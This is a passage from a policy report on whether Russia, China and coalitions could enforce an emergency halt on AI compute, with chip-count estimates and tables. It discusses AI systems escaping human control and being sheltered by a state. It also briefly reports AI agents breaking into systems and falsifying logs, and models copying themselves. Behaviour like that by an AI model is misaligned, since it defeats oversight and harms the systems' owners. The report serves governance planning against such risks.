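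The best-documented recent supply route for AI chips into Russia runs through India. Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, used data from two trade-tracking firms to show that the pharmaceutical company Shreya Life Sciences exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. Specifications for 998 of them list Nvidia H100s. Each server holds eight chips, so the 998 contained almost 8,000 H100s, with about three times the compute of Russia's six largest supercomputers.

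The servers were worth about $300 million and went to two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S., according to TechSpot. The trade records don't show who uses the servers now. The exports broke no Indian law, so Washington could have closed the route only by persuading the Indian government or pressuring Dell, Nvidia and their resellers.

It is unclear how much still arrives this way. In NewsInfo's *ИИ требует не умов, а видеокарт*, Dmitry Zavalishin, the head of a Russian IT group, says companies can order ordinary processors through friendly countries but cannot bring in enough GPUs to train and run powerful models. But some chips clearly get through, since the Russian cloud company Selectel rents out H100s and H200s, which both went on sale after Nvidia stopped selling to Russia.

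Chinese chips are the obvious alternative, and in May 2026 Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said he hoped to run GigaChat on them. The most likely choice is Huawei's Ascend 950, but Sberbank would have to compete for supply with ByteDance, which has ordered $5.6 billion worth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*.

Two months earlier, a T1 director was more optimistic, saying Chinese manufacturers were ready to ship tens of thousands of cards within months at prices about a third below Nvidia's, according to Rambler's *Российские разработчики нейросетей готовы перейти на китайские чипы*. He may have meant Huawei's smaller competitors, and T1 has an interest in promoting alternatives to Nvidia. Thirty thousand cards as fast as the Ascend 950 would add about 15,000 H100e and nearly double Russia's stock. There is little sign of such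 deliveries so far, and in November CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* still described Russian companies as severely short of chips.

Russian companies could also rent computing power in China, but there is little public evidence that they do so on any scale. bne IntelliNews' *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub* describes trade in the opposite direction, in which cheap electricity draws Chinese customers to Siberia. A 10 MW server farm costs about $475,000 a month to run there and more than $1.1 million in Shanghai.

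Russian companies have been looking for data center space abroad, particularly in Kazakhstan, since the Ukrainian drone strikes, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes*. A coalition supporting the halt could ask the Kazakh government to cut power to any AI chips they move there.

### State plans and what limits them

The Russian government wants far more AI compute than the country has. Officials estimate that Russia will need another 2.5 to 3 GW of computing capacity by 2032 or 2033, according to *России не хватает вычислительных мощностей* (2026). Draft criteria from October require at least 30 MW for a "federal" AI data center and 10 MW for a regional one. In both, AI equipment must draw at least 30% of the power used for computing. A federal center at these minimums could power about 7,000 H100s.

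The government's planned spending is far below what its ambitions would require. If AI equipment took the minimum 30% of the new capacity, that part alone would cost roughly $30 billion at Epoch AI's standard cost per gigawatt. The government plans to spend a little over 70 billion rubles ($0.9 billion) on AI by 2030, plus 32 billion rubles on subsidized loans for data centers. In November 2026 President Putin proposed public-private partnerships to build data centers next to existing power stations, according to Interfax's *Путин предложил разработать механизм ГЧП, чтобы строить ЦОДы для ИИ*. The Russian technology investor Stepan Gershuni says a serious competitor would need billions or tens of billions of dollars, which Russian businesses don't have, according to UNIAN's *Війна в Україні фактично "ховає" великі амбіції Росії у сфері ШІ*.

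Chips limit Russia even more. Its most advanced chipmaking program aims for 65-nanometer production by 2030, about 25 years behind the leading manufacturers. Russian companies assemble AI servers, but only with foreign GPUs. In October a government working group proposed allowing foreign AI chips in critical infrastructure and state systems because there are no Russian ones, according to CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026).

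Some of Russia's announced computing projects are smaller than they sound. HSE University in Moscow is building a cluster for language models with more than 360 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic. Chips usually run at half that speed or less in 8-bit arithmetic, so the cluster has the computing power of about 90 H100s, half that of the single Nvidia rack that Bloomberg traced to Shanghai. An older plan called for up to ten supercomputers by 2030 with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs*. All ten together would have had fewer chips than Colossus 1, an American cluster with 200,000 chips of that generation.

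About 80% of Russia's data centers are in Moscow and St. Petersburg, where the power grids are close to their limits, according to Kurir's *PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC!*. The Moscow region expected to add 66 MW in 2026 instead of the planned 199 MW. Putin has ordered a program to build data centers in the coal regions of Kuzbass and Yakutia, far from the front, and the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, wants data centers put underground, according to Эксперт's *Владимир Путин поручил составить план строительства ЦОДов в регионах угледобычи*.

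The war has also given the Russian government more power over private data centers. Since November, their owners have had to reserve 10% of capacity for Russian online services, and the authorities can take over that capacity within 24 hours. The rule would make it easier for the government to carry out a halt if Russia joined one. If Russia refused, officials could use the same capacity to keep a model running after its owner had lost a data center.

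### Moscow's position on limits to AI

Russian officials object more to foreign control over AI than to rules themselves. At a conference on November 26, 2026, Putin said Russia must never again be in a situation where someone presses a "button" and everything stops, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*. He was referring to Western companies leaving after the invasion of Ukraine, but an American halt order would also fit that description. He also said that Russia itself must set the safety requirements for its models, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026).

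In the same speech, Putin called for rules on what AI agents may not do without human supervision, according to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026). But he opposed "excessive bans" and said that blocking technologies was impossible.

In July a Russian deputy foreign minister, Dmitry Alimov, expressed concern that 90% of the world's AI capacity is in the United States and China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives the same total, with 75% in the United States and 15% in China. Russia might therefore see a halt run by those two countries as a way to protect their lead. But in May Putin and Xi Jinping signed a declaration that supports China's proposal for a global AI governance body, and Russia would probably find a halt easier to accept if China had helped to design it. Neither Alimov's remark nor the declaration directly addresses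 an emergency halt.

### Belarus, Iran and North Korea

Russian officials have discussed putting some of the country's AI data centers in Belarus, which has close ties to Moscow, but this does not show that Belarus has much AI compute today. Iran and North Korea are also under sanctions and could use middlemen as Russia does. Planners should allow for the possibility that either country has AI chips, but any estimate of how many would be a guess.

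### Why a tiny share can still matter

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. In the summer of 2026, setting up a leading language model in Russia cost 38.8 million rubles on average, or about $510,000, according to CNews' *В России зафиксирован почти трехкратный рост стоимости внедрения ИИ* (2026). That is roughly the price of two of the 1,111 servers from India, so together those servers could support more than 500 such installations. A leaked frontier model might need several times as much hardware, but Russia could still run many copies.

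A refuge for a dangerous AI system therefore needs only a modest number of chips, a copy of the model and a government willing to protect the site. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) similarly argued that countries outside the main AI powers could offer their supercomputers to developers for training highly capable AI. The largest training runs have since outgrown most such machines, so the argument is now stronger for running models than for training them.

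Russia would have reasons not to shelter an AI system that had escaped human control. A copy that attacked banks or power grids could attack Russian ones too, and Russia might not be able to stop it later. But these reasons would persuade Russian officials only if they believed the danger was real, and they may distrust American evidence during a war in which the United States has armed Ukraine.

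They might also want to keep the model for themselves. Sberbank says Russian developers are six to nine months behind their American and Chinese competitors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. Outside experts put the gap at years, which fits better with how few chips Russia has. On either estimate, a leaked frontier model would be better than anything Russian companies have built, and Moscow would have to switch it off to comply with a halt order.

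## Would China cooperate in an emergency halt?

About 10% of the world's AI compute is in China, and only the Chinese government could switch most of it off. In an emergency, the government would have to believe the warning, want to stop, and be able to make its companies stop. It would also have to prove that they had stopped, because other governments would not keep their AI systems off for long if they thought China's were running.

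Beijing could also order a parallel halt on its own authority, perhaps after a phone call from Washington, instead of joining a US-led one. In a US-led halt, Washington would decide which systems are dangerous and when they may restart, and Beijing would carry out the order. Both would shut down the same chips, but Chinese leaders would find a parallel halt much easier to accept. Other governments could rely on it less, since Beijing could end it at any time. Under either kind of halt, Beijing could also tell ByteDance to end its jobs outside China, in Johor.

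### What the two governments have agreed

China's proposals for governing AI fit a parallel halt better than a US-led one. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping launched in October 2023, says that AI must always remain under human control and that all countries have an equal right to develop it. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries from doing so. In 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organization with headquarters in Shanghai. A Washington-led coalition that told other countries to switch off their computers would look a lot like the exclusive groups the initiative opposes.

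The agreements between the two governments are narrower.

| Date | Meeting | What they agreed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Any other use of AI; a way to check |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits; a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count; what happens after a warning |
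| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Humans take part in major military decisions, according to Washington | A written text |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" on AI, according to Trump | Any details |

The September agreement is the best documented, because both governments published it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides would exchange views on AI risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House fact sheet has almost the same content but calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

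The Shenzhen understanding on military AI rests on one American official's account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both presidents want a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump himself announced the joint guardrails the day after the meeting. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on their contents or when the two sides would negotiate them.

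The channel exists to pass on warnings, and no published text obliges either government to stop an AI system after receiving one. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as "without a commitment to slow AI development". Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

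Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that one likely trigger for a warning is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects warnings to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should quickly hear of any incident involving nuclear command systems. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Until then, officials could share only what they happen to know.

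The Chinese side seems to want more detailed rules than the published text contains. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists questions for the next round, including which model behavior counts as a serious loss of control, how soon a government must report it, and what should happen to a government that fails to report. A reporting deadline with consequences would be a real commitment, but only to talk. The account is close to the government but does not set its negotiating position.

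### Whether the November round took place

Both governments said in September that they would hold the dialogue again in November. China's Commerce Ministry counted an exchange during the September trade talks as the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. On November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

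There is no public evidence that the second session happened. Bessent and his counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the summit, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The same report, in December, called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News had reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for November 27, the day after Thanksgiving and so an unusual date for American officials. Neither government seems to have published a result. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed in an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin that later rounds discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

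Technical staff could still meet quietly, but an earlier attempt at talks is discouraging. The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the Biden administration left office without holding a second round.

The dialogue is also part of the trade negotiations, which Bessent and He lead. It therefore involves senior officials who meet often, but a quarrel over tariffs or minerals could interrupt it. Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026) reports that Washington was already complaining in September that Beijing had not kept its promises on critical minerals. Neither the US Treasury nor China's trade negotiators would normally order a data center to shut down.

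### Would Beijing believe the warning?

Chinese officials would probably distrust an American warning they could not check. Chinese state media have argued that American calls for caution serve American interests. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called in September for slower AI development, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who said that the executives and the politicians who opposed them both aimed to contain China. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the same companies were adding computing power, releasing new models and preparing to sell shares. The newspaper speaks for a government with its own interests, but the observation is fair, and a Chinese official who received a warning from Washington would probably think of it.

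Washington's export controls make China's cooperation harder to secure, as the dispute over kill switches in Nvidia's chips showed. A government that suspects the United States of wanting to disable its computers will scrutinize an urgent request to turn them off. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) also mention American accusations that Chinese companies steal AI technology, but they found experts who see room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

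China's cooperation would depend heavily on the kind of evidence available. Beijing would find it hard to accept a classified prediction that a model might escape, but if a model had already broken into Chinese computers, Chinese investigators could examine the traces themselves. Most of the 2026 incidents were actual break-ins. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to falsify logs, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, warned at a forum in Hong Kong that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, many warnings would come after some damage had been done, which would make them easier to believe.

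Chinese scientists could also vouch for a warning. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two openly available models, one of them Alibaba's, had followed instructions to copy themselves onto a computer in at least half of the trials. The work shows that Chinese laboratories study the danger on their own initiative, though how much it proves about escape is open to question. If they had a copy of the leaked model, they could test it in isolation and report to Beijing within days, but an order that must take effect within hours would leave them little time.

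### Would Beijing want to stop?

Xi has said several times that AI must remain under human control. He repeated this to Trump in Shenzhen and called on both countries to prevent AI security risks, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China should build risk warning and emergency response systems for AI. The national emergency plan, revised two months earlier, already listed AI among the risks to prepare for. These statements don't commit China to any specific action, but the Party's strong concern with control gives it an obvious reason to dislike an AI system that nobody can control.

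Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, has given the clearest sign of which restrictions Chinese advisers would accept. At the Hong Kong forum he rejected a general slowdown, saying "Development is paramount", but said that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. That would cover a halt aimed at one runaway model, but it would cover a halt of all frontier training only if officials could show that the training itself was producing such systems.

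In Venice in September 2024, a group of Chinese and foreign scientists, including Andrew Yao of China and Yoshua Bengio of Canada, called for international agreements on emergency preparedness, with incident reports, agreed danger signs and contingency plans. Such statements give both governments a text to start from. Chinese leaders listen to some of the signatories, but none of the signatories could order a shutdown.

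China's economic plans give it a reason not to cooperate. The government's "AI Plus" program, published in August 2025, aims to have AI agents and devices used across 70% of key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The more hospitals, factories and ministries depend on AI, the more a halt on inference would disrupt them.

There is also the fear that a halt would freeze an American lead, which has little basis for a halt of a few days but is reasonable for one of several months. If a training halt lasted half a year while chip factories kept running, Nvidia would make about 11 million H100e at its 2026 rate and Huawei about 440,000. That gap would grow without a halt too, but Chinese developers would lose time in which better algorithms might have made up for it. Beijing would therefore want to know exactly when a halt would end before agreeing to one.

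Chinese officials have not encouraged the idea of slowing down. In September the Russian site iXBT reported that China's foreign ministry saw no reason for a pause. In the words it quotes, however, the ministry only promises "open, inclusive" development of AI for everyone's benefit, so the refusal may be partly the journalist's interpretation. Trump has also claimed that China shares his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". But he opposed new limits at the time, and his claim fits poorly with Xi's request for joint work on security risks, so it is better evidence of his own view than of Beijing's.

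Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September result may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He told a panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement on AI harder. Yuyuan Tantian reports that the Americans and Chinese it spoke to were more optimistic, saying that both sides were willing and that the problem was how to proceed. So far, events fit McGuire's view better. The two presidents said more about AI in November than in September, but their officials have published no rule, threshold or procedure.

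### Could Beijing stop its own companies?

Chinese regulators, unlike their American counterparts, have the legal power to order a company to suspend a generative AI service offered to the public in China, under rules in force since August 2023. The rules exempt research and development that the public cannot use, so they would not cover a training run or a model that a company uses only internally. Free Press Journal notes that China still has no comprehensive AI law, though Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on one.

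The lack of a precise statute would probably matter little in an emergency, because Chinese officials don't need one to phone a chief executive or have the power cut. The best precedent is China's ban on bitcoin mining, which, like AI computing, runs in large halls of specialized chips. On June 18, 2021, authorities in Sichuan province told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mining sites by June 20. Miners there and elsewhere in China shut down, and much of the world's mining capacity went offline within weeks.

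The ban also shows where such an order fails. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of world mining fell to about zero in July and August 2021, then rose back above 20% in September. They concluded that many Chinese miners had kept working secretly, hidden behind foreign internet addresses. Large registered data centers could hardly operate secretly for long, but owners of smuggled chips might, and so might a local government that wanted to keep its main employer open.

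Chinese AI companies have also switched off parts of their products when the state's interests required it. During the national university entrance exams in June 2025, several chatbots, including Alibaba's and ByteDance's, stopped analyzing photographs to keep students from cheating. The restriction was small and its date was planned, but it suggests that the leading companies can coordinate a change to services with many millions of users, and that they don't need much persuading.

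Stopping one particular model would be harder than stopping a whole company. Anyone can download an open model, and a university with a few servers could run it without telling the ministry. For the first day or two, the quickest order would probably be to close whole data centers and reopen them after checks, but this would also do the most economic damage.

### Could Beijing prove it?

Outsiders can already watch the cooling equipment at China's largest known sites, which would help confirm a halt at places like Horinger. For smaller sites, Beijing would have to supply the evidence. It could release electricity readings from its grid companies or let a few foreign inspectors into sites the other side picks. Either step is technically possible within days. It would be much harder to show that a data center still serving hospitals had stopped running a banned model.

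The existing agreements offer no help with verification. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons has no inspections either. Each side takes the other's word, which would be less tolerable for a promise about which machines are running now than it is for one about the distant future.

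Smuggled chips give Beijing another reason to refuse inspections. Foreign inspectors in Chinese data centers would see how many restricted Nvidia chips are there, and American prosecutors could use the serial numbers to trace the suppliers. Chinese owners might hide those machines before inspectors arrive, including the ones that most need checking. Washington could remove this obstacle by promising not to use anything learned during a halt to enforce export controls. Congress would hate such a promise, and there is no sign that anyone has proposed it to Beijing.

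### Would the United States pass the same test?

Beijing would surely ask whether the United States was stopping too. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so a halt that applied equally to both would idle far more American chips. This could make a joint halt more attractive to Beijing, but it also gives American companies and politicians a strong reason to object.

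The United States would be little more likely than China to believe a warning from the other. If Beijing warned that a Chinese model had escaped, American officials would have to decide whether the warning was honest, a cover for an attack or an attempt to slow them down. Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. He said in November that the best defense was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

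American leaders have also been reluctant to halt AI development. Trump says that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" that would "control or stifle" AI, according to VOA, though he added in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it". House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the country would lose its advantage over China under a moratorium. Trump's announcement of joint guardrails suggests more willingness to restrain AI, but so far it is only an announcement. Statements from companies are more convincing evidence of that willingness. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI say that they slowed internal development in recent months, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that this put his company at a real competitive disadvantage.

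The US government has weaker legal powers than the Chinese government. Chinese officials probably see the export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline in June as one more American restriction on access to technology, so it would be a poor example to cite when asking them to switch off their own models.

The United States could prove that it had halted more easily than China could. Outside analysts can learn more about American commercial data centers from permits and company disclosures, and journalists would report one that kept running. China would still have no way to check American military and intelligence sites. If the United States stopped its largest commercial clusters first and let China watch, that would do more to ease China's suspicion of a trick than any message through the incident channel.

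### What past crises suggest

Past crises offer some evidence about how Beijing behaves under pressure, as opposed to what it says.

| Crisis | What Beijing did | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Collision of a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter, April 2001 | Left American calls unanswered | For hours |
| New coronavirus, January 2020 | Published the virus's genome | Over a week after state laboratories had it, according to the Associated Press |
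| New coronavirus, January 2020 | Closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million | Eight hours after announcing it |
| House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Suspended several military talks | Within days, for over a year |
| Chinese balloon over the United States, February 2023 | Declined a call from the US defense secretary | The same day |

In these cases the Chinese government halted activity at home quickly but was slow to talk to foreigners. If an AI emergency followed the same pattern, the incident channel would depend on Beijing sharing bad news early, which it has done worst, and would make no use of its ability to impose a quick domestic halt, which it has done best. A coalition should perhaps expect to learn of a Chinese halt from satellite images before Beijing reports it.

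The 2008 financial crisis is a more encouraging precedent for parallel action. China announced a 4 trillion yuan stimulus that November, days before G20 leaders first met to discuss the crisis. It acted for its own reasons, and the rest of the world benefited. Stopping a dangerous AI could work the same way if Chinese leaders saw the AI as a threat to China.

None of these comparisons is close. Spending money is more appealing than shutting down an industry. In 2001 and 2023 the two militaries were quarreling, whereas a runaway model could threaten both countries. The virus came from inside China, so officials there had more to hide than they would if an American company had lost control of a model.

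Military contacts have since recovered. The US and Chinese militaries held crisis-communication talks in Washington on November 2 and 3 and met on maritime safety in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two sides had also promised at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. The meetings are better evidence of cooperation than another statement about human control, because they are actions. But they took place in a calm period, and Beijing suspended talks of this kind in 2022, when they would have been most useful.

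### Which requests Beijing might accept

Whether China would cooperate depends on what a coalition asks for. If a leaked American model were attacking Chinese banks, Beijing would probably order every copy in China shut down within hours, with or without a request. It would be acting independently of the coalition, and foreign governments might learn little about how well the order had worked.

China's response to a one-week stop of frontier training is harder to predict. Beijing might agree if the evidence were public, the United States had visibly stopped first and the halt had a fixed end date. Without those conditions, it would probably refuse or delay its answer until the week was over. Any government would find it difficult to order a broad halt on inference for more than a day or two, and China seems very unlikely to accept an open-ended, American-led freeze on its AI.

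The two governments could improve these odds before an emergency with fairly little effort. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, suggests that they start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. They could then name officials who have the power to order a shutdown, and test whether those officials can be reached at night. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

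## How much compute different coalitions would leave running

If the United States halted AI only on its own territory, about 28% of the world's AI compute would keep running. If every country except China joined, about 10% would. These figures are based on data from Epoch AI, which places 72% of AI compute in the United States, about 10% in China and 18% elsewhere. The actual share left running could be higher because some owners on coalition territory would miss or ignore the order, or lower because the United States can also stop some machines abroad.

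### The formula and the groups

Uncovered compute (U) is the sum, over all groups of chips, of each group's size (N) times the fraction the coalition cannot stop (f):

U = N₁ × f₁ + N₂ × f₂ + N₃ × f₃ + …

If China has 4 million H100e and refuses to join, f is 100% and China adds 4 million to the sum. If China joins but misses one chip in twenty, f is 5% and it adds 200,000.

The groups must not overlap. Oracle's 84,000 H100e on Batam are in Indonesia, have an American operator and probably serve a Chinese tenant, so they could be counted three times. The groups below are therefore based on who could stop the chips. In the United States, China and allied countries, that is the local government. Elsewhere, it is the operator if American, and otherwise the tenant if Chinese. "Allies" here means the European countries, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia.

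With a world stock of about 40 million H100e in late 2026, the location shares put 28.8 million in the United States, 4 million in China and 7.2 million in the rest of the world. Another estimate supports the Chinese figure. The think tank IFP puts the compute available to China at 4.6 million H100e, of which Chinese companies rent about 1 million abroad, according to ServerNews. That leaves 3.6 million inside the country.

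Dividing up the other 7.2 million takes more guesswork. Malaysia, Indonesia and India have about 1.2 million and the Gulf perhaps 0.4 million. Allowing 0.6 million for Thailand, Singapore, Brazil, Russia and everyone else leaves 5 million for the allies. Europe has about 2 million of that, based on the 5% share in *Compute Forecast* by Europe 2031, a scenario project about Europe's future in AI. Nobody seems to have published a combined count for the other allies.

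| Group | Size (million H100e) | Not stopped by the US alone | Not stopped by the US, allies and American operators | Not stopped if China joins them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28.8 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Allied countries | 5.0 | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| American operators in other countries | 0.4 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Chinese tenants of non-American operators abroad | 1.1 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
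| Gulf state companies | 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Other operators in non-allied countries | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| China, smuggled chips | 1.1 | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| China, all other chips | 2.9 | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| **Uncovered compute (million H100e)** | | **11.8** | **6.7** | **2.3** |
| **Share of the world's stock** | | **29%** | **17%** | **6%** |

The percentages are judgments, and readers can substitute their own. The American figure is low because a few orders would reach most of the compute: Epoch AI estimates that five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute. The figure also depends on the government having the legal power to give those orders, which it does not yet have. Allied governments would each have to act under their own laws, and a host government might switch some American-operated machines back on.

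We assume the allied coalition would halt none of the compute that Chinese tenants use abroad, because the US rental rule does not switch off installed chips. If Beijing joined, it would probably miss some tenants hidden behind intermediaries and miss more smuggled chips than registered ones.

The first column slightly understates how much compute the United States would stop, because Washington would surely also ask Oracle and Microsoft to halt their foreign sites. If American operators run 48% of compute outside the United States, as their share of investment in Richardson and colleagues' data suggests, and nine-tenths of that compute stopped, the total left running would fall from 11.8 million to about 8.7 million.

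If China joined the allied coalition, 4.4 million fewer H100e would keep running, a reduction of two-thirds. Other countries might then follow, as Scher and colleagues expect. If the Gulf companies and the other non-allied operators stopped nine-tenths of their chips, about 1.6 million H100e would still be running, or 4% of the world's stock.

### Which unknowns matter most

Smuggled, rented and Gulf compute are all uncertain, so the next table varies one at a time. When one of these estimates rises, the allied countries' stock falls by the same amount, because the world total counts each chip once, wherever it ended up. The range for smuggled chips is 0.5 to 2.7 million H100e, which is Epoch AI's 90% range for the end of 2025 scaled up to late 2026 in proportion to the median.

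| What varies | Range (million H100e) | Uncovered without China | Uncovered with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips in China | 0.5–2.7 | 6.1–8.2 million | 2.1–2.7 million |
| Chinese tenants of non-American operators | 0.6–1.9 | 6.2–7.4 million | 2.2–2.4 million |
| Gulf chips that nobody in the coalition can stop | 0–0.6 | 6.5–7.0 million | 2.1–2.6 million |
| American chips that escape the order | 0–1.4 (0–5%) | 6.1–7.5 million | 1.7–3.1 million |

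Smuggling matters most when China stays out of the halt, but only if China's 10% share excludes smuggled chips. If the 4 million already includes them, as seems likely for many, more smuggling would not change that column.

Once China joins, the largest uncertainty is how much American compute would keep running. The United States has so many chips that if the halt missed 5% of them, 1.4 million H100e would still be running, more than the median estimate for all the smuggled chips in China. A coalition that included China would gain more from a complete list of American data centers than from trying to bring in the Gulf states.

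For rented chips, whether the host government agrees to stop them matters at least as much as how many there are. If Malaysia and the other hosts stopped nine-tenths of them, the allied coalition would leave about 1 million fewer H100e running. The US rental rule could reduce the amount of compute that Beijing's cooperation would stop. After the rule came out, data centers in the region had spare capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. If all 1.1 million H100e passed from Chinese tenants to local operators who refused to stop, a coalition that included China would leave 3.1 million running instead of 2.3 million.

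China could also enforce the halt less well than the table assumes. About a fifth of the world's bitcoin mining resurfaced there after China banned it in 2021. If a fifth of all chips in China escaped the halt order, the total left running with China in the coalition would be 2.6 million.

An error in the world total would change every compute figure but not the percentages. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold in either direction from the median. An error that large could put the allied coalition's uncovered compute as low as 4.4 million H100e or as high as 10 million. The world total of 40 million H100e is also an extrapolation, which adds further uncertainty.

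### Why a small share can be a lot of compute

A coalition that included China would leave about 6% of the world's AI compute running. That is still 2.3 million H100e, as much as Meta owned at the end of 2025 and more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI was using, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

By the same estimates, OpenAI had about 400,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 100,000 at the end of 2023. One percent of today's world stock is therefore as much as OpenAI used for all its research, training and customers two years ago. Huawei's Horinger campus alone has nearly as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4.

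What an AI system can do depends on how much compute went into it, whatever share of the world's stock that was. Since the stock is growing fast, a limit set as a percentage becomes looser every year. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, has proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of America's, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. At the end of 2025 that cap would have been about 1.4 million H100e. It would now be 2.9 million, without anyone having changed the rule. (China is over it either way, with about 14% of the American stock.)

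### From chips to training time

Large training runs get perhaps 40% of an H100's peak of 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Dividing a run's total FLOP by 4 × 10^14, and then by the number of chips, gives its length in seconds.

| Cluster (H100e) | Example | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
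| 760 | Size at which the US rental rule applies | 38 days | 52 years |
| 1,000 | | 29 days | 40 years |
| 81,000 | Huawei's campus at Horinger | 9 hours | 179 days |
| 100,000 | | 7 hours | 145 days |
| 584,000 | DayOne's campus at Nusajaya, once full | 1 hour | 25 days |

The smaller run is at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and the larger is about the size of the largest known training runs from 2025. The earlier estimate of 15 days for a cluster at the rental threshold was based on 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. With those assumptions, the times in the table would be 2.5 times shorter. Horinger would probably take longer than the table shows, since Huawei's chips have a poor record in large training runs.

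During a one-week halt, an uncovered cluster of 100,000 H100s would complete only about 5% of a frontier run. A cluster of about 4,100 H100s could start a new run and reach 10^24 FLOP in the same week.

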